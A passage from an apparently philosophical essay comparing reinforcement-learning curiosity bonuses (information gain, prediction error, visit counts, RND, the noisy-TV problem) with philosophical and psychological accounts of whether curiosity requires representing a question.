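Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, made information gain practical for agents whose states and actions are continuous quantities, such as positions and forces. Their agent has a model that predicts the next state from the current state and the action. The model is a Bayesian neural network, which means that the program doesn't store a single number for each weight but a bell curve of possible values, with a mean and a spread. Together, the curves represent the agent's beliefs about the model's parameters, θ. After each observation, the program calculates how these beliefs would change and adds a bonus:

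total reward = task reward + η × KL(new beliefs about θ ‖ old beliefs about θ)

The number η sets the strength of the bonus. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a new set of probabilities is from an old one. It is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of each value's new probability to its old one. Averaged over the observations the agent might make, it equals the expected information gain about θ.

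With the right box, θ could be the bias. The first card then gives a bonus of 0.279 bits, whichever colour it is. If that card is red, a second red card gives 0.104 bits and a blue one gives 0.383 bits. Red is then twice as likely as blue, so the average bonus for the second card is 0.197 bits, as in the table.

By undoing the lean towards red, the blue card raises the entropy of the agent's beliefs about the bias by 0.098 bits, while a second red card would lower it by 0.345 bits. Ebrahimi and colleagues explain that the fall in entropy and the divergence have the same average, but only the fall in entropy can be negative in a single case. So the agent can get its largest bonus from a card that leaves it more uncertain about the bias. A child who wanted to know how biased the box was might find that card interesting, but it wouldn't bring her closer to knowing.

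How changes in belief add up over time also matters. Viteri and colleagues compare several rewards for such changes and find that some can favour learning only part of the truth, in stages, over learning all of it at once. The sum of information gains avoids this if later gains are not discounted, there are finitely many possible worlds, and each starts with a nonzero probability.

Exact updating is usually impossible for a neural network, so VIME approximates it. The program also divides each change by a typical value from earlier experience, so the bonus measures the size of a change relative to recent ones rather than the number of bits the agent gained. Houthooft and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks that gave a reward only for success, such as driving a car out of a valley or swinging a pole upright. An agent that explored by adding random noise to its controls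 almost never succeeded, and VIME did significantly better. This is good evidence that the bonus helps an agent explore, but success at these tasks doesn't measure how much the agent learned about any particular question.

Newer methods approximate the same quantity with less computation. *CIG* (2026) trains several predictors on the agent's experience and rewards the agent for going where they disagree, because an observation there will show which of them are mistaken. At the right box, the predictors would all settle near a half, so they would stop disagreeing much even though they would keep making errors. *CIG* also accounts for earlier steps in the same sequence, so the agent gains little from an observation that would only repeat what those steps taught it. On twelve tasks, with and without random distractions, it was the only method in the top group every time. The July 2026 proposal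 to reward only information gain estimates that gain from an approximate count of visits, with a penalty for outcomes that vary at random.

### When the target is the whole model

In VIME and CIG, the target is all the parameters of a model, not one issue such as the colour of a card. The corresponding question is roughly "How does the world respond to what I do?" This target works well for the two boxes. If the model contains the left card's colour and the right box's bias, the agent expects to gain 1 bit from the left box and 0.279 bits from the right one. It should look in the left box once, then turn to the right box, where the rewards get steadily smaller.

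Lu and colleagues point out that identifying a complex environment typically takes an enormous or infinite number of bits. The right box alone requires infinitely many, because its bias could be any number between 0 and 1. They reserve the term "curiosity-driven" for an agent that gathers all this information indiscriminately. They warn that such an agent may spend its lifetime on irrelevant facts, a problem they call the curse of curiosity. They also quote Ronald Howard's remark that losing all one's money in the stock market and eating whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally probable.

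Their remedy is a *learning target*, a smaller quantity for the agent to seek information about. The target should contain a modest number of bits, and knowing it should let the agent act with little regret, which means collecting almost as much reward as the best policy would. Suppose an agent had two boxes like the right one, with different biases, and earned a point for every red card. *Which box gives red more often* would be a better target than the exact biases, because it has only two possible values and is enough to decide which box to open.

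A learning target is much closer than a whole model to the content of ordinary curiosity. The child at the left box wants to know the colour of the card, and a fact about the hinges would not answer that question, however many bits it contains. People can also be curious about very general questions, such as "How does the world work?", but an agent with that target has no reason to prefer the colour of the card to any other fact that carries the same number of bits. An agent's learning target is also good only if it helps the agent collect reward, whereas the child may have no use for the colour.

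Some bonuses are tied to particular questions. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) describes an agent that plays a series of matches. One part of its bonus rewards reducing uncertainty about the game's hidden parameters, and the other rewards reducing uncertainty about where relics are. For each location, the program stores the probability that a relic is there and rewards a fall in its entropy, much as an agent might earn a bonus for finding out whether the left card is red. The weights on both parts shrink from match to match, so that the agent explores in early matches and in later ones uses what it has learned.

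The designers of this agent chose both issues and decided how much each was worth. Lu and colleagues say that a learning target reflects the designer's intent and need not appear anywhere in the agent's algorithm. They find it unclear what target, if any, the designers had in mind for DQN, a well-known type of agent that learned to play arcade games. This weakens the claim that the agent has a question, but the origin of the target can't be the whole objection, because a teacher who sets a puzzle can make a child curious about a question the child didn't choose. It matters more whether the question belongs to the agent or only to someone's description of it, and a target that exists only in the designer's intentions is unlikely to belong to the agent.

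### Information about a question without curiosity about it

Even if the bonus formula includes a target variable, the machine needn't have an attitude towards a question. A statistician can work out that the next card has an expected gain of 0.197 bits about the bias without wanting to know the bias. The same look also gives information about countless other variables, including whether the box favours red and what the next card will be. The gain is measured relative to a question as a distance is measured from a starting point, and this doesn't require any attitude towards the question.

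A program that uses information gain as a bonus calculates the gain for one target and not the others, and the result changes what the agent does. An agent with a bonus for learning this card's colour will keep opening the right box, while an agent with a bonus for learning the bias will gradually lose its incentive to do so. Unlike a bonus that the program can calculate only after the look, *expected* information gain can be calculated while the box is still closed, which is when the child is curious. An agent that chose its actions by the expected gain about the left card's colour would be guided, before it looked, by a quantity about the right question.

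Such an agent might still fit the desire-to-know view better than the questioning view. Bernardo showed that choosing an experiment for its expected information is a special case of maximizing expected utility. As Ebrahimi and colleagues describe the result, the agent reports a probability for each value of the unknown quantity, and its utility is a score that depends on the probability it gave the true value. An agent that chooses this way acts as if it wants accurate beliefs about *Q*, and a proposition can describe the state of having them. The mathematics doesn't require a further attitude whose content is the question itself.

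Research on people gives another reason to distinguish what an information measure targets from what curiosity is about. In *Diverse motives for human curiosity*, Kobayashi, Ravaioli and colleagues (2019) varied the average and spread of prizes to separate a possible desire to reduce uncertainty about the total reward from a possible desire to find out about an individual prize. Information about one prize also reduces uncertainty about the total, so an experimenter can't tell which question a person wants answered just from their asking to see the prize.

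Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo, in *Quantifying Curiosity*, tried to measure the influence of two such questions separately. Participants watched a team of miners dig in one of two mines and find either gold or rocks. Each mine had a fixed chance of producing gold, which the participants had to learn. They knew that on 30% of trials a bandit stole the gold from both mines and left only rocks. After each of 50 outcomes, they rated from 0 to 100 how curious they were about whether the bandit had intervened.

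Finding rocks could mean that the mine had produced no gold or that the bandit had taken it. Learning the truth would fully answer the *local* question, "Did the bandit intervene this time?" It would also help with the *global* question, "How often does this mine produce gold?", because rocks left by the bandit are no evidence against the mine. The researchers used a model with a uniform prior over each mine's chance of gold, like the one for the right box. Under this model, if the first outcome is rocks, there is a 46% chance that the bandit intervened. Learning whether he did would bring 0.996 bits about the local question and only 0.078 bits about the global one. If the outcome is gold, he can't have intervened, so being told this would bring no information about either question.

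In the first experiment, with 101 adults, expected learning about the global question accounted for 31% of the variation in curiosity on its own, and expected learning about the local question accounted for 16%. All the sequences in that experiment happened to begin with clear evidence of which mine was better. The second experiment, with 99 adults, used sequences of choices that people had made in an earlier study, and there local learning accounted for more of the variation (27%) than global learning did (22%). In both experiments, the two kinds of expected learning together predicted curiosity almost as well as a model that also included surprise and uncertainty about the mine.

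*A computational approach to disentangling the triggers of curiosity* reports larger studies with a similar model. Among 848 adults, curiosity followed local learning more closely than global learning, surprise or uncertainty. In a further study of 310 people, the preference for local learning was stronger in adults than in children aged five to nine. These results make local learning the better-supported predictor, at least for adults.

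The earlier experiments provide limited evidence about causes. Participants couldn't look for signs of the bandit, so their ratings may not match what they would do to find out. Local learning was also exactly equal to local uncertainty, because the answer would have removed all of that uncertainty, so the experiments can't show whether people respond to how much they don't know or to how much they expect to learn. The same relation makes average surprise equal to information about the card's own colour.

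Still, the global result is a problem for inferring what people are curious about from the information measure that best predicts their curiosity. Every rating was about the bandit, but in the first experiment the best single predictor measured information about the mine. A person can be curious about one question partly because its answer would help answer another. A bonus based on that predictor would reward learning how often the mine produces gold, even though people were rating their curiosity about whether the bandit had been there.

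## Whether the question belongs to the agent or to its description

Suppose an agent gets a bonus only for information about the colour of the left card. An observer can say that the agent is trying to find out what colour the card is, and this describes its behaviour well. But people also say that water finds the lowest point in a basin, and nobody thinks the water is curious where that point is. Someone who says that the agent has a question could mean any of these:

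- The agent represents the question. Some state inside it stands for the question, and the agent behaves as it does partly because it is in that state.
- The question is implicit in how the agent works. No single state stands for it, but mentioning it helps to explain what the agent does.
- The question is an observer's gloss. It belongs only to the description, and an explanation without it would lose nothing.

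Carruthers earlier defended the questioning view and held that even very simple animals represent questions. In *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, he argues that curious animals need not represent questions, and that calling the questions implicit adds nothing. MetaTOC lists him as the paper's only author and gives 23 February 2026 as its online publication date in *Mind & Language*.

### Curiosity without questions

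"Motoric" means relating to movement. The theory keeps the signal of ignorance that Carruthers used to defend the questioning view in *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* (2024), but the signal now leads directly to action.

Suppose an infant meets a new mechanical toy. A group of neurons signals that the toy is unknown, which sets off investigative actions such as looking, grasping and putting the toy in the mouth. Some of these actions are innate and others are learned, but all begin automatically unless something inhibits them. The infant's brain also predicts the result of each action and gives the prediction a positive or negative value, called valence, so that handling the toy seems attractive. As the infant gets to know the toy, the neurons' signal weakens. This learning is rewarding, so the infant is more likely to investigate in the same way next time. The infant doesn't need a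 state with the content *what that is* at any point in this process.

Some parts of the theory have independent support. In a 2010 experiment by Krieglmeyer and colleagues, participants pressed keys to move a figure up or down a screen, depending on whether a word in the middle was a noun or an adjective. They were faster when this moved the figure towards a pleasant word or away from an unpleasant one, although the word's pleasantness was irrelevant to the task. The impulse seems to be as abstract as "get closer to that thing", without specifying the movement. One successful model of how people decide whether a string of letters is a word includes a separate unit that becomes more active as recognition fails, much like a signal of ignorance. But neither line of research was about curiosity, so they don't show that ignorance triggers an impulse to investigate.

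On this theory, asking a question aloud is another investigative action. For example, a parent reading to a child wonders aloud what the little bear will do, then turns the page. The next page satisfies the child's curiosity, and the child learns that such words come before a rewarding discovery. On the questioning view, the child already has a state with a question as its content and only has to learn to express it.

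### The case against represented questions

Carruthers's first objection to the questioning view is that it has difficulty explaining gradual learning. Seeing one corner of a maze should answer the young rat's question *what is around here*, yet the rat keeps exploring.

Carruthers considers the reply that speakers often mean something more demanding than their words. A visitor who asks "What is near here?" just before lunch means places to eat, so mentioning a church doesn't answer the question. For someone thinking of buying a house, the church may be part of an answer, and a full answer would mention everything the buyer considers relevant. If the content of curiosity is like what a speaker means, learning can satisfy it by degrees. Carruthers objects that the question then becomes too complicated for a bee, or even a rat.

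Even a simple question can be answered gradually. No single card answers "How biased is the right box?", but the agent gains information about it as the cards come up. The same is true of *What is around here* if only a complete map of the maze would answer it. Defenders of the questioning view still have to explain what makes this the rat's question, rather than the easier one that a single corner would answer.

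The questioning view also requires concepts such as *where* and *who*, or simple representations like them. A signal of ignorance can be graded, like a sense of loudness, and needs no concepts, so the motoric theory could cover insects too. This argument from simplicity depends on how demanding the question concepts are. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, explained animals' searches for information by a curiosity-like motivation that directs questions at the environment, rather than by thoughts the animals have about their own minds. Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, suggests we could think of a bee's concept of *where* as structuring its mental map. That makes the concept less demanding, but the question is then closer to being implicit in how the bee finds its way than to being represented by the bee.

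Carruthers's remaining objection is that the questioning view has trouble explaining how people weigh curiosity against other motives. Fear makes a bear's approach seem bad, and a desire for cake makes the cake seem good. In each case the value attaches to what the state is about, and the brain can weigh one value against another. Even bees trade off the strength of a sugar solution against unpleasant heat. People can weigh curiosity in the same way, as when someone wants to see what a bear will do but is afraid of it. But it is unclear what it would mean for the question *what the bear will do* to seem good or bad. If it is getting an answer that seems good, then the person has to anticipate learning something, which brings back the thoughts about knowledge that the questioning view was designed to avoid.

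On the motoric theory, value attaches to actions, such as standing still and watching. Carruthers thinks defenders of the questioning view should also accept that the brain evaluates actions this way. If they do, they can explain trade-offs as well as he can, and his only remaining objection is that positing a question is unnecessary.

Reinforcement learners already make trade-offs like this. They estimate the value of actions, and the weights α and β determine how much a bonus counts relative to a task reward. An agent can therefore trade exploration against points in a game without assigning a value to any question. Some other part of the agent might still represent a question.

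In the agent with a squared-error bonus, the best candidate for a part that represents the question is the predictor, since its output for the left box is about the colour of the card. But the predictor produces this output in the same way whether or not the agent has anything left to find out. *Wondering on and with Purpose* describes wondering as considering various propositions that might answer a question, and nothing in this agent considers that the card might be red and then that it might be blue. At most, the predictor does something like understanding a question, which Friedman distinguishes from the attitudes that resemble asking one. The predictor also doesn't motivate the agent. The value estimate moves the agent to open the box, but it is only about reward.

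### Whether implicit questions explain anything

Carruthers accepts that one could call a question implicit in an animal's curiosity. For example, when ignorance of its surroundings makes an animal explore in widening circles, we might say that it is implicitly asking *what is around here*. He dismisses this as "a mere gloss" and contrasts it with cases in which implicit information does explain something. The visual system works out shapes from shading as if light came from above, without needing an explicit premise that it does. Similarly, people who see John look into a box conclude that he knows what is in it, without consulting a premise that seeing leads to knowing. In both cases, a rule takes the place of an explicit premise. Carruthers finds no such rule in exploratory curiosity. He thinks the entire explanation is that exploring seems attractive, learning is rewarding, and learning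 reduces the urge to explore.

It leaves out *which* learning reduces the urge. When the chimpanzee hears the second-ranking male threaten the dominant one, she looks up to see who will win. If she then hears the dominant male flee, she should lose interest even without seeing it. Learning what the two males had been eating should make no difference. We can predict both results from the question *who will win*. Carruthers can explain them too, since the sound would strengthen one group of neurons, which would then suppress the signal of ignorance. But his explanation depends on which groups are competing. There is one for each possible winner, and on the usual account a question just is a set of possible answers. Here the question helps explain the chimpanzee's behaviour, because we can use it to predict which evidence will end her search.

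Other cases fit less well. Nagel discusses Carruthers's imagined example of a cat with an unfamiliar mechanical toy. Competing groups of neurons in the cat's brain represent a mouse, a ball, a piece of paper on a string, and the toy's being unknown. The toy is none of the three familiar things, so the right answer to *what that is* isn't among the alternatives.

An implicit question is also more plausible for some learning agents than for others. Suppose two agents are identical except that one gets a bonus for learning each new card's colour and the other for learning the right box's bias. Only the first keeps opening the box, so citing their questions explains a real difference in behaviour. A list of the bonuses each agent will receive would cover only the situations someone had thought of. If a technician unexpectedly repaints the inside of the box, we can still infer from the target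 variables that neither agent will get a bonus for seeing the new paint. With random network distillation, by contrast, the target doesn't correspond to any question about the boxes, so any question we attribute to that agent only redescribes its attraction to unfamiliar sights.

Even where a question is implicit, it may belong more to the training than to the trained agent. If the designers switch off both the bonus and the learning, the agent may keep opening the same box out of habit. The question then explains only how the agent acquired the habit.

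### Surprise as a reward

Nagel also explains curiosity without requiring the animal to have a question, but defends the idea that curiosity is a desire for knowledge. The most basic kind of learning corrects wrong predictions, so animals learn when events surprise them. If surprise is also a reward, they will look for surprising situations and learn faster.

Nagel compares this with thirst. The function of thirst is to keep the whole body's fluids in balance, but neurons in the forebrain respond to the concentration of ions, which is a proxy for that balance. In curiosity, surprise is the proxy and gaining knowledge is the aim, so an animal must be able to feel surprise but doesn't need a concept of knowledge. The proxy can mislead, since a surprising illusion may produce a false belief.

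Animals and people often explore when they have nothing obvious to gain. Rats that had gone without food for 24 hours explored fresh bedding before eating the food in their cages. In a 2016 experiment by Hsee and Ruan, participants who thought they were waiting for another study could pass the time by clicking pens. Pens with red stickers gave a mildly painful electric shock, pens with green stickers were harmless, and pens with yellow stickers might be either. In four minutes, participants clicked an average of 4.16 yellow pens, 1.69 green ones and 1.03 red ones.

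Nagel applies the same account to reinforcement learners, and follows the field's practice of attributing mental states to them. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, received rewards only for the results of games. Nagel thinks it still knows which move is best in many positions, because the move's being best led AlphaZero to rank it first. Agents can therefore gain knowledge without curiosity, at least when feedback comes quickly. Curiosity helps when rewards are rare. AlphaZero's successor MuZero, which also had no bonus, scored no points in *Montezuma's Revenge* after a million rounds of training.

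Nagel's Oxford lecture *Knowledge and surprise* (2023) gives the same account and discusses questions only at the end, as something curious humans ask each other. In ordinary conversation, listeners say "oh" more than once a minute, typically because they have just learned something. Nagel wonders whether people ask questions to map what others know, as rats map their surroundings.

One difficulty is that "surprise" has two meanings. Nagel says that random static on a screen is unsurprising because we have no particular expectations about the next pattern. Measured in bits, however, each pattern is extremely surprising because it was so improbable. *A nice surprise?* (Clark, 2017) distinguishes surprise in the usual sense from this technical quantity, called surprisal. For someone who knows the odds, every card from the right box has a surprisal of 1 bit, but a red card is not surprising.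 A bonus for surprisal is therefore a poor model of an appetite for surprise. Nagel acknowledges that curious agents can get stuck flipping coins, which is a version of the noisy-TV problem.

Nagel has to explain why people click yellow pens but don't feel a constant urge to flip coins. The proposed answer is that a click shows what kind of pen it is, which creates expectations that later events might violate. In this respect, a yellow pen is like the left box and a coin is like the right box. The distinction is good, but the results of the click and the flip could be equally surprising. The person learns a lasting fact only from the pen, so the desire for knowledge explains more here than surprise does.

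In another of Nagel's examples, someone has promised not to open a sealed envelope. After three days on the hall table, the envelope looks the same, but the person's curiosity about its contents keeps growing. Nagel uses the case against Carruthers's earlier view that curiosity begins when something violates an expectation. The motoric theory can allow for this case, since a passing thought about the letter could set off the signal of ignorance.

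The envelope example is also a problem for treating curiosity as an appetite for surprise. A loud bang in the street would be surprising too, but it wouldn't satisfy anyone's curiosity about the letter. Nagel can reply that opening the envelope seems attractive because similar actions have led to surprises before. That connects the curiosity to opening the envelope, but not yet to what the letter says, which the person could also learn from a phone call.

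### What an error signal is about

The error behind a bonus might have content for the agent even if that content isn't a question. Shea (2014), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that certain brain signals represent something about the animal's own expectations. Some neurons that release dopamine fire more when a reward is unexpected and less when an expected reward doesn't arrive. According to Shea, this signal indicates how far the actual reward for an action differed from the expected one, and instructs the brain to revise the expectation up or down.

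Under Shea's test, the correctness of such a signal must depend on the *content* of another representation. For example, a remark that the price on a tag is lower than last week's is about the tag's content, while a remark that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer is about the tag but not its content. The dopamine signal passes because it is correct only if the expectation was wrong by the amount the signal indicates.

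Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, extend the argument to errors in predictions about the world. On the theory they use, a signal sent from one part of a system to another represents whatever it must match for the second part to succeed reliably. A model can use an error signal to improve only if the signal matches the size of its mistake, so the signal represents the size of the mistake. They apply this to a theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input, though they don't regard that theory as settled.

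An agent with a squared-error bonus has both kinds of error. When it first sees the red card in the left box, its prediction of 0.5 is off by 0.5, so the bonus is 0.25. If its value estimate for opening the box was zero, it also receives 0.25 more reward than it expected. Suppose that at the right box the prediction stays at 0.5 and the value estimate, ignoring later rewards, has settled at 0.25. The agent then gets exactly the reward it expected every time, but its prediction of the colour is still off by 0.5.

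If Pain and Mann's account applies to this agent, the error about the colour represents how wrong its prediction was. This is an assessment of an answer, not a question, and it comes only after the agent looks. The content also depends on which part of the program uses the number. The predictor uses the error to improve its forecast of the colour. The part that learns values uses the bonus only as an amount of reward, and would treat 0.25 points from a game the same way.

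Some agents can forecast their own errors, as one version of Schmidhuber's 1991 system did. Nagel describes a 2018 design by Haber and colleagues in which a self-model tracks the situations where the agent's predictions fail. The agent chooses action sequences that it expects to expose more failures. This forecast resembles Carruthers's signal of ignorance, because it exists before the agent looks and it influences the search. But a forecast that a prediction will fail doesn't specify what the agent is ignorant of.

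### Testing for a question of the agent's own

If an agent really represents a question, its state should single out one issue, guide a search for the answer, and let the agent recognise the answer even when it comes from something other than that search. Small changes to the boxes would test each of these requirements.

Suppose the left box also contains a lamp that flashes a random colour whenever the box opens. A child who is curious only about the card will stop opening the box once she has seen the card. An agent with a bonus for errors in predicting the whole scene will keep opening it because the lamp remains unpredictable, so the agent's state doesn't single out the card. An agent with a bonus only for information about the card's colour will stop, as the child does, but its question may still be only implicit.

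To show that the agent represents the question, we should be able to change the question without changing anything else about the agent. The child can stop wondering what colour the card is and start wondering who put it there, and her search changes to match. If an agent had an internal state that specified its current target, and changing only that state redirected its search from the card's colour to its size, that would be good evidence that the state represented a question. If someone has to rewrite the bonus formula to redirect the agent, the question is at most implicit.

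To test whether the state guides a search, we could lock the left box but put a small window in its side. A child who wants to know the colour will look through the window, even if she has never done this with a box before. A model-free agent, which only stores values for actions it has tried, would have to discover the window by accident. A model-based agent, which has a model of its environment, could work out that an untried action would reveal the card. Nagel compares this to a driver who hears that the usual exit is closed and plans a new route. Passing this test isn't decisive, because an abstract impulse to get closer to the box could also lead an animal to the window. A preference for the window over an equally close view of the hinges would be stronger evidence.

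Finally, suppose a screen outside the boxes shows the colour of the left card. A child who trusts the screen has her answer without opening the box. The agent with a squared-error bonus may not benefit. If its predictor hasn't learned that the screen matches the card, the prediction stays at 0.5. If the predictor has learned this, opening the box would bring almost no bonus. The agent may still open it, because unless its value estimate takes account of the screen, that estimate won't fall until the agent has opened the box.

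An agent does better if it chooses actions by their expected information gain about the card's colour and knows how reliable the screen is. If the screen is always right, the expected gain from opening the box falls from 1 bit to zero. If the screen is right nine times in ten, the expected gain falls to 0.469 bits, so the agent still has some reason to look. Passing this test doesn't show that an agent represents a question either, since even if the motoric theory is true, the chimpanzee could pass it when she hears how the fight ended.

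A single failure wouldn't prove that the agent has no question, since even Lois can have the answer to her question about Clark Kent without recognising it. In a 2026 abstract on MetaTOC, Ori Hacohen and Kenneth Aizawa argue that systems can represent something without being able to detect their own errors, and that requiring them to do so would exclude representations that researchers have proposed to explain visual illusions. An agent might similarly represent a question and fail to recognise the answer. But if its search only ever ends when it has repeated the same action until the bonus runs out, we have no reason to attribute more to it than a learned preference for that action.

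## Bonuses that continue after the answer is known

Some agents keep opening a box or watching a screen long after there is nothing left to find out. The cause may be randomness in the environment, a bonus based on visits rather than knowledge, a record of past observations that the program regularly erases, a predictor that forgets or can't learn, or an outdated value estimate. The agent still has the answer in only some of these cases, so the ignorance norm, which forbids curiosity about what one knows, can't apply to all of them in the same way.

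### A television in the maze

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the noisy-TV problem, which had been a thought experiment. They used a 3D maze of nine rooms and gave the agent a task reward only for reaching the goal, in the room furthest from the start. Without a bonus, the agent never found the goal. With a prediction-error bonus, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Agents learned much more slowly, although some still reached the goal consistently after long enough training.

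Some of these agents predicted the kind of features ICM learns, which tend to leave out anything unrelated to the agent's actions. These features gave no protection here because the agent's own action changes the channel. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) also identifies noise that the agent can trigger as the weakness of this method.

The large-scale study found no such effect in video games, but the later work on random network distillation (RND) found one. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent that scored only 400 had a bonus for failing to predict the next observation, and Burda and colleagues saw it walk back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent near a doorway couldn't tell whether one more step would take it through.

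Bhaskara and Wang measured how much such behaviour impairs learning. Their grid world has 900 cells, each with a pattern of 200 pixels that are either on or off. Cells in one half of the grid keep their patterns, while cells in the other half show a new random pattern at each visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how far the agent's predictions were from the true patterns in the unchanging half. Guessing 0.5 for every pixel would give an error of about 7.07.

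| Bonus | Final error in the unchanging half (average of five runs) |
|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND, applied to the pattern | 6.84 |
| Visit count | 5.59 |
| Improvement after one update | 2.94 |
| No bonus, random moves | 2.35 |
| RND, applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate of what will remain | 1.86 |

Agents with a bonus for raw error abandoned the unchanging half within the first few thousand steps, and their predictions ended up no better than a constant guess. Four of the six bonuses did worse than no bonus. Random moves work unusually well in this grid because no obstacles separate the two halves, but the result still shows that a bonus can make an agent learn less.

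RND's bonus fades even at the right box because that box can show only two sights, which the predictor learns. The bonus continues for 200 random pixels because they can form 2²⁰⁰ patterns, so practically every pattern is new to the predictor. Randomness therefore sustains RND's bonus only when the outcomes keep looking unfamiliar.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports a milder effect. An agent with RND spent roughly two to four times as much of its time in the room with the noisy TV as an agent using SGCRL, a goal-directed method. The extra time did little additional harm, since the noise lowered the RND agent's success rate by about 11% and the SGCRL agent's by about 8%. The RND agent also visited 91% of the possible states, compared with 36% for the SGCRL agent. High coverage is a common measure of good exploration, but the TV's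 changing output had added to the number of states, so the RND agent's coverage partly reflected its time in the room with the TV.

### Bonuses for progress

One remedy is to give the agent a bonus for learning instead of for error. Linke and colleagues found that whether this works depends on the predictor as well as the bonus. In their simplest test, an agent chose among four sources of numbers. One was constant, two were noisy around a fixed average, and one drifted slowly. A sensible agent would learn the constant quickly, sample the noisy sources until it knew their averages, and then spend most of its time on the drifting source, because only that source always provides something new to learn.

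They first used predictors that move a fixed fraction of the way towards each new number. Such a predictor never settles on a noisy source, so when the bonus was the size of the change in its estimate, the agent kept going back to the noise. They then added a method called Autostep, which reduces the fraction when errors keep switching between too high and too low, as they do with noise. With Autostep, the same bonus led the agent mostly to the drifting source and gave the lowest overall error of any they tested, 0.108, compared with 0.292 for a squared-error bonus. This bonus also did best in a harder test with eight sources, some of which drifted or jumped. The sources were independent and the agent could reach any of them in one step, so these tests leave out much of what makes a maze difficult.

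A recent method by Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, uses a second network to estimate how large the predictor's error was before its latest update. The bonus is

bonus = expected log error before the update − log error now

At the right box, a predictor that has settled at 0.5 has the same error before and after each update, so the bonus is zero. Hou and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about the noise and the model, the bonus is zero exactly when the agent has gained no information about the model's parameters.

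They tested the method on a simulated car in a valley, with an added action that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. Without the noise, their agent covered 76.5% of the possible combinations of position and speed, and four of the six rival methods covered more. With the noise, it covered 67.0%, and the best rival covered 61.0%. The noise reduced the coverage of a method using the same kind of features as ICM from 90.9% to 12.8%. The lead over the best rival is uncertain because there were only five runs and the results varied widely, but the ICM-like method's drop is too large to be chance.

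Bhaskara and Wang's critic also works well, but not perfectly. By step 400 its estimate of the noise was within 5% of the true level, long before the agent had learned the unchanging patterns. The agent still spent 29% of its last 5,000 steps in the random half, while an agent given the true noise level from the start spent less than 5% there.

### Bonuses that count visits

A count bonus depends on how often the agent has been in a state. Burda and colleagues mention two versions that researchers have used, 1/*n* and 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of visits. With 1/√*n*, the first look in the left box earns a bonus of 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. The bonus is the same whether the predictor has had the colour exactly right since the first look or has learned nothing.

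In the earlier calculation with the left box, the squared-error bonuses of 0.25, 0.0625 and so on never add up to more than a third, however often the agent looks. The total of the count bonuses reaches almost 200 after 10,000 looks and keeps growing without limit. Count bonuses also treat both boxes alike. Linke and colleagues left them out of their comparison because in their test such bonuses would make the agent sample every source equally often.

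The count can also be low when the answer is already known. A predictor that has learned to use a screen outside the boxes can predict the left card's colour before the agent has ever opened the box. The bonus for opening it is then at its highest, because the count is still zero.

Researchers disagree about how well bonuses based on visit counts work when there is noise. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs* cites evidence that counting visits reliably keeps agents away from noisy TVs in small grids, although counting is impractical in environments with very many states. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, agents with a count bonus did much worse than agents that moved at random. Bhaskara and Wang note that the bonus spreads visits broadly, whether or not the agent can learn anything from a cell. This can't be the whole explanation, because the random agents also divided their time between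 the two halves of the grid.

RND's bonus falls with repeated visits, somewhat like a bonus based on visit counts, but less predictably, because, as *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out, the rate depends on how the network happens to learn. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND agents that had collected all the points they could reliably get often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that they do this because such dangerous moments are hard to reach and therefore stay rare in the agent's experience.

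### Records that start afresh

Many learning problems come in episodes, such as single games, after which the agent goes back to the start. An episodic bonus rewards the agent for reaching states it has not yet met in the current episode. Hou and colleagues classify Never Give Up, a 2020 method by Badia and colleagues, as an episodic-bonus method. Never Give Up keeps a record of what the agent has seen and clears it when a new episode begins.

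Suppose each episode allows the agent ten looks, and the bonus is 1 for any sight that is new in that episode. The red card in the left box earns 1 in every episode, even though the predictor already predicts red by the second. This happens because the program erases the record it uses to calculate the bonus between episodes, but keeps what the predictor has learned.

In the large-scale study, the bonus depended on a predictor that kept learning across games, so the record was not cleared when a new game began. The agents tended to avoid dying. Burda and colleagues explain that death would have returned them to the beginning of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. A purely episodic bonus would still reward the beginning as much as it did in the first game.

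Hou and colleagues found that their own version of Never Give Up earned no points in *Montezuma's Revenge* after 50 million steps. They had to write it themselves because the original developers had released no code, so the result is weak evidence about the original method. A low score also wouldn't show whether the agent was returning to places it already knew.

### Predictors that forget or can't learn

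A neural network uses the same weights to produce many predictions. An agent might learn to predict 1 for the red card in the left box, then open the right box a thousand times. Training on the right box's cards could lower the left prediction to 0.8. The next look in the left box then earns a bonus of 0.04, although the card hasn't changed.

Bhaskara and Wang argue that bonuses based only on the latest observation can encourage forgetting, because they don't reward the agent for keeping earlier predictions accurate. The argument is reasonable, but their experiment doesn't distinguish forgetting from never having learned. Their own bonus would also reappear after forgetting, since the current error would rise while the critic's estimate of the unavoidable error stayed low. That would be useful, because the agent would relearn the card.

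Other predictors never learn the answer. Suppose the predictor's input doesn't include which box is open. If the agent opens both boxes equally often, the best single prediction is 0.75, halfway between the left card's value of 1 and the right box's average of 0.5. The agent then gets a bonus of 0.0625 every time it looks in the left box, no matter how often it has looked before. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues note that limitations like this can have the same effect as real randomness. The agent can't tell from the bonus alone which of the two is causing it.

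A bonus can also end too early, while there are still places the agent has never been. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) describes how the RND bonus can disappear over time because the predictor has become good at matching the target network in general.

### Value estimates that outlast the bonus

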